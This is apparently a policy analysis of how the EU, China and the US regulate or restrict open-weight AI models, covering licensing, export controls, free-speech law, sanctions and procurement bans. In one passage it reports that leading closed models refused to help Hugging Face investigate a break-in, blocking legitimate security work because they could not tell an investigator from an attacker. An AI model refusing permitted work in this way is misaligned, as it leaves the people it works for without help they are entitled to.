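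To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. The licences for Kimi K3 and Ergo require large hosts to sign a separate agreement, so neither model seems to qualify. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the licensing condition.

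The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues explain that developers can't easily monitor misuse once the weights are public, so the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will build on the model.

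Training computation is an imperfect measure of risk. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold of 10^25 operations and that Kimi K2.5 used less than the threshold, although the two models are about equally capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably over the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, like this one, would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Other large models have trained on about that many or more.

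The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. (The Commission's proposal of November 2025 to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned a different set of rules, for high-risk uses of AI.)

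The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but companies that had already downloaded it would still have their copies. The exemption probably has little effect on market share, since it mainly saves developers paperwork. European companies would be affected more if a developer decided the remaining duties weren't worth the trouble and excluded companies in Europe from its licence, as Meta did with some Llama models.

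Özcan and colleagues found no British rules aimed specifically at open-weight models in mid-2025. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services covered both open-weight and proprietary models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

### Possible Chinese restrictions

China may soon limit foreign access to its most advanced AI models, both closed and open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, describes a month of meetings about such limits between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. China's commerce ministry led the talks. Two of the story's three unnamed sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

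In May, a group of Chinese legal experts suggested tiered rules for releasing AI models and tools. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be available only inside China.

The talks had not stopped open releases by early December. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and DeepSeek's December policy allows the company to publish even frontier models with committee approval. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still described the limits as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

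A developer can refuse foreign customers on its own API, but it can't keep weights published in China from spreading abroad, so limiting overseas access to an open-weight model would in practice mean not publishing it. Such a limit could affect market shares more than any American measure so far, because China has direct authority over the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models. Open-weight models could lose share within months if Amazon, Nvidia and others didn't supply replacements, because customers on Vercel's gateway switch models quickly.

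### The limits of export controls

American export controls apply when a controlled item leaves the country or when someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside it, which the law calls a "deemed export". There is an exception for published software. When the Biden administration created a control on the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, it too left out models whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. (Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* describes the control on weights as not currently enforced. Either way, it has no practical effect.)

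Removing the exception for published weights would not recall existing copies. It also wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing, since American export controls govern what leaves the United States. It would most affect American developers such as Amazon and Nvidia. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that they would have to check who was downloading their models, which would end open access and probably weaken American open-source AI without doing much about foreign threats. The checks would also do little about misuse by Americans.

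The order against Anthropic in June tested whether export controls can cover a hosted model. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it needed a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the restriction applied to all foreign nationals.

The Harvard essay doubts that this was lawful. A customer who sends Claude a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released any technology. The government could reply that distillation lets a competitor copy a model's abilities from its answers. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not count as a release, just as the deemed-export rules do not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously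 reconstruct source code from it.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

The essay accepts that giving someone the weights themselves probably does count as a release. Export law is therefore strongest for weights a lab keeps private, weaker for access to a hosted model, and of almost no use for weights anyone can download.

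The June order may have helped open-weight models. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, it damaged foreign users' trust in American AI, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged its customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. The two companies' sales messages don't show how many customers switched.

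### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

If the United States required developers to get a licence before publishing model weights, they could argue that the requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak. It is not yet clear whether weights count as speech.

Developers' best precedent for challenging limits on releasing weights is a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused to let him export the source code or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court ruled that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional, according to another Lawfare article. Developers can argue that weights also communicate information to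 people with the right training and tools. Researchers publish them so that others can study, test and build on their work.

The case against protection starts with how weights differ from source code, which programmers write in a language that other people can read. An algorithm sets the weights, which are mainly used to make a machine work, and nobody can read trillions of them to learn what the developer meant.

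In February 2026 a federal appeals court affirmed that computer code can be protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). But the court ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to share designs for 3D-printed guns, because the company had not provided enough facts to show that its code was expressive. A model developer might find this even harder to show.

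Even if weights are speech, the government could still regulate them in some cases. Courts are more lenient towards a law aimed at what software does than one aimed at the ideas it expresses. A licensing system is more likely to survive a legal challenge if officials have clear criteria and short deadlines, and if applicants can get a quick court decision. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle whether weights are speech.

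Developers would have a much weaker claim against a rule that only limits what the government buys. A ban on private use could raise a different free-speech issue, because Americans have some right to receive information from abroad.

### Banning or discouraging Chinese models

Support for banning Chinese models grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that when the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the list. But by mid-October it had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

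The Entity List and sanctions work differently. Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what others may export to it, but doesn't stop Americans from using its products. Zhipu is already on the list, but its GLM 5.2 was one of the two models behind the rise in open-weight spending on Vercel's gateway in July. Listing can make it harder for a developer to get chips, which may weaken its later models, but it does little to reduce use of the models it has already published.

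Financial sanctions could reduce use more directly, because they can bar Americans from doing business with a company. If Moonshot were sanctioned, American customers would have to stop paying for its API. Large American hosts could no longer sign the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires, so they could not legally sell the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires no such agreement, so sanctions might not stop Americans from hosting its models.

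American sanctions law doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials", however, and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. Congress can avoid the problem by passing a law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2025, but the case involved a Chinese-controlled service that collected Americans' data. The ruling would be a weaker precedent for banning a copy of Qwen that runs entirely on an American company's machines.

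Uren opposed an outright ban, citing an attack in July in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours instead of days. A ban would have removed this option, although closed labs could also solve the problem by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions.

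Many American technology companies also objected to restrictions on open models. *Nvidia And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, signed a letter in July calling for an open American model ecosystem. OpenAI joined two days after Sam Altman praised the letter. Amazon and Anthropic had not signed by 27 July.

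Prior also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying for tighter rules on open-weight releases. This is compatible with Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban, since a company can support testing or other restrictions without wanting a ban. The letter's main request was for more American open models, so companies could sign it without defending Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, separately told Axios that American companies should be free to use Chinese open models.

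The government could also discourage the use of Chinese models with official warnings. In their September advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the advisory focused more on copying from American labs than on warning users. A bill in Congress would publicise the risks of using Chinese models. Warnings would probably have more influence on banks, hospitals and other companies that have to justify their suppliers to regulators than on start-ups that use DeepSeek to save money.

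### Restrictions on government purchases

Congress has gone furthest with restrictions on what the government may buy and use. On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and make them remove any they already use. Agencies also couldn't buy software that relies on those models. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

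Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would apply only to the Defense Department. It would bar the department from buying or using models from listed developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent. The ban would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation or other methods.

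Neither measure was law in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill passed by the full House with the version approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, which might not include Section 1651.

Purchase restrictions work even when a model's weights are public, because they bind the buyer. An agency can refuse a product built on Qwen even though anyone can download Qwen. It is harder to find out which model a product uses. Section 1651 might require the Defense Department to reject Cursor's Composer 2, but only if the department knew it was built on Moonshot's Kimi. Distillation is even harder to trace, because a model trained on Kimi's answers contains none of Kimi's weights.

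Purchase bans may affect market share mainly through private contractors. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may find it cheaper to drop Chinese models entirely than to maintain two versions of its product. Companies with no federal business could keep using them. Such bans would probably move some use from Chinese open-weight models to American ones such as Ergo, and some to closed models.

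### Supplying alternatives

Governments can also try to reduce the use of Chinese models by helping American companies offer better ones. In early September Congress was advancing a bill to promote the adoption of American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Private companies are already adding to the supply of American open models. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model in early October, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December.

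The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading labs a "safe harbour" from antitrust law, which they want so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. In return, the labs would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are currently irregular.

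The effect on market share would depend heavily on the length of the delay. With a three-month delay, Anthropic could have published Claude Fable 5.1 in early December, and the United States would have had an open-weight model about as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. With a six-month delay, Anthropic could have published only Fable 5, which was roughly as good as Ergo.

Labs would prefer the longer delay because customers would probably have moved nearly all their traffic to newer models by then. The risk checks could also block the strongest models, whose hacking abilities are the main reason people want to restrict releases. The proposal might therefore give the public many useful models, but none as capable as the best Chinese ones.

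The American government is also trying to slow Chinese developers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, Chinese companies could rent such chips in third countries. The rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

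Anthropic said in October that it had acted against distillation by banning tens of thousands of accounts and cutting by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that defences like these could reduce the need for the government to step in.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined pressure as a serious threat to Chinese developers. Existing Chinese models would keep working, so any effect on market share would come from later releases. If new ones were weaker, some customers would probably move to American open-weight models and others to closed ones. But less computing power could also lead Chinese developers to publish more weights, because other companies would then pay for the computers that run the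 models for customers.
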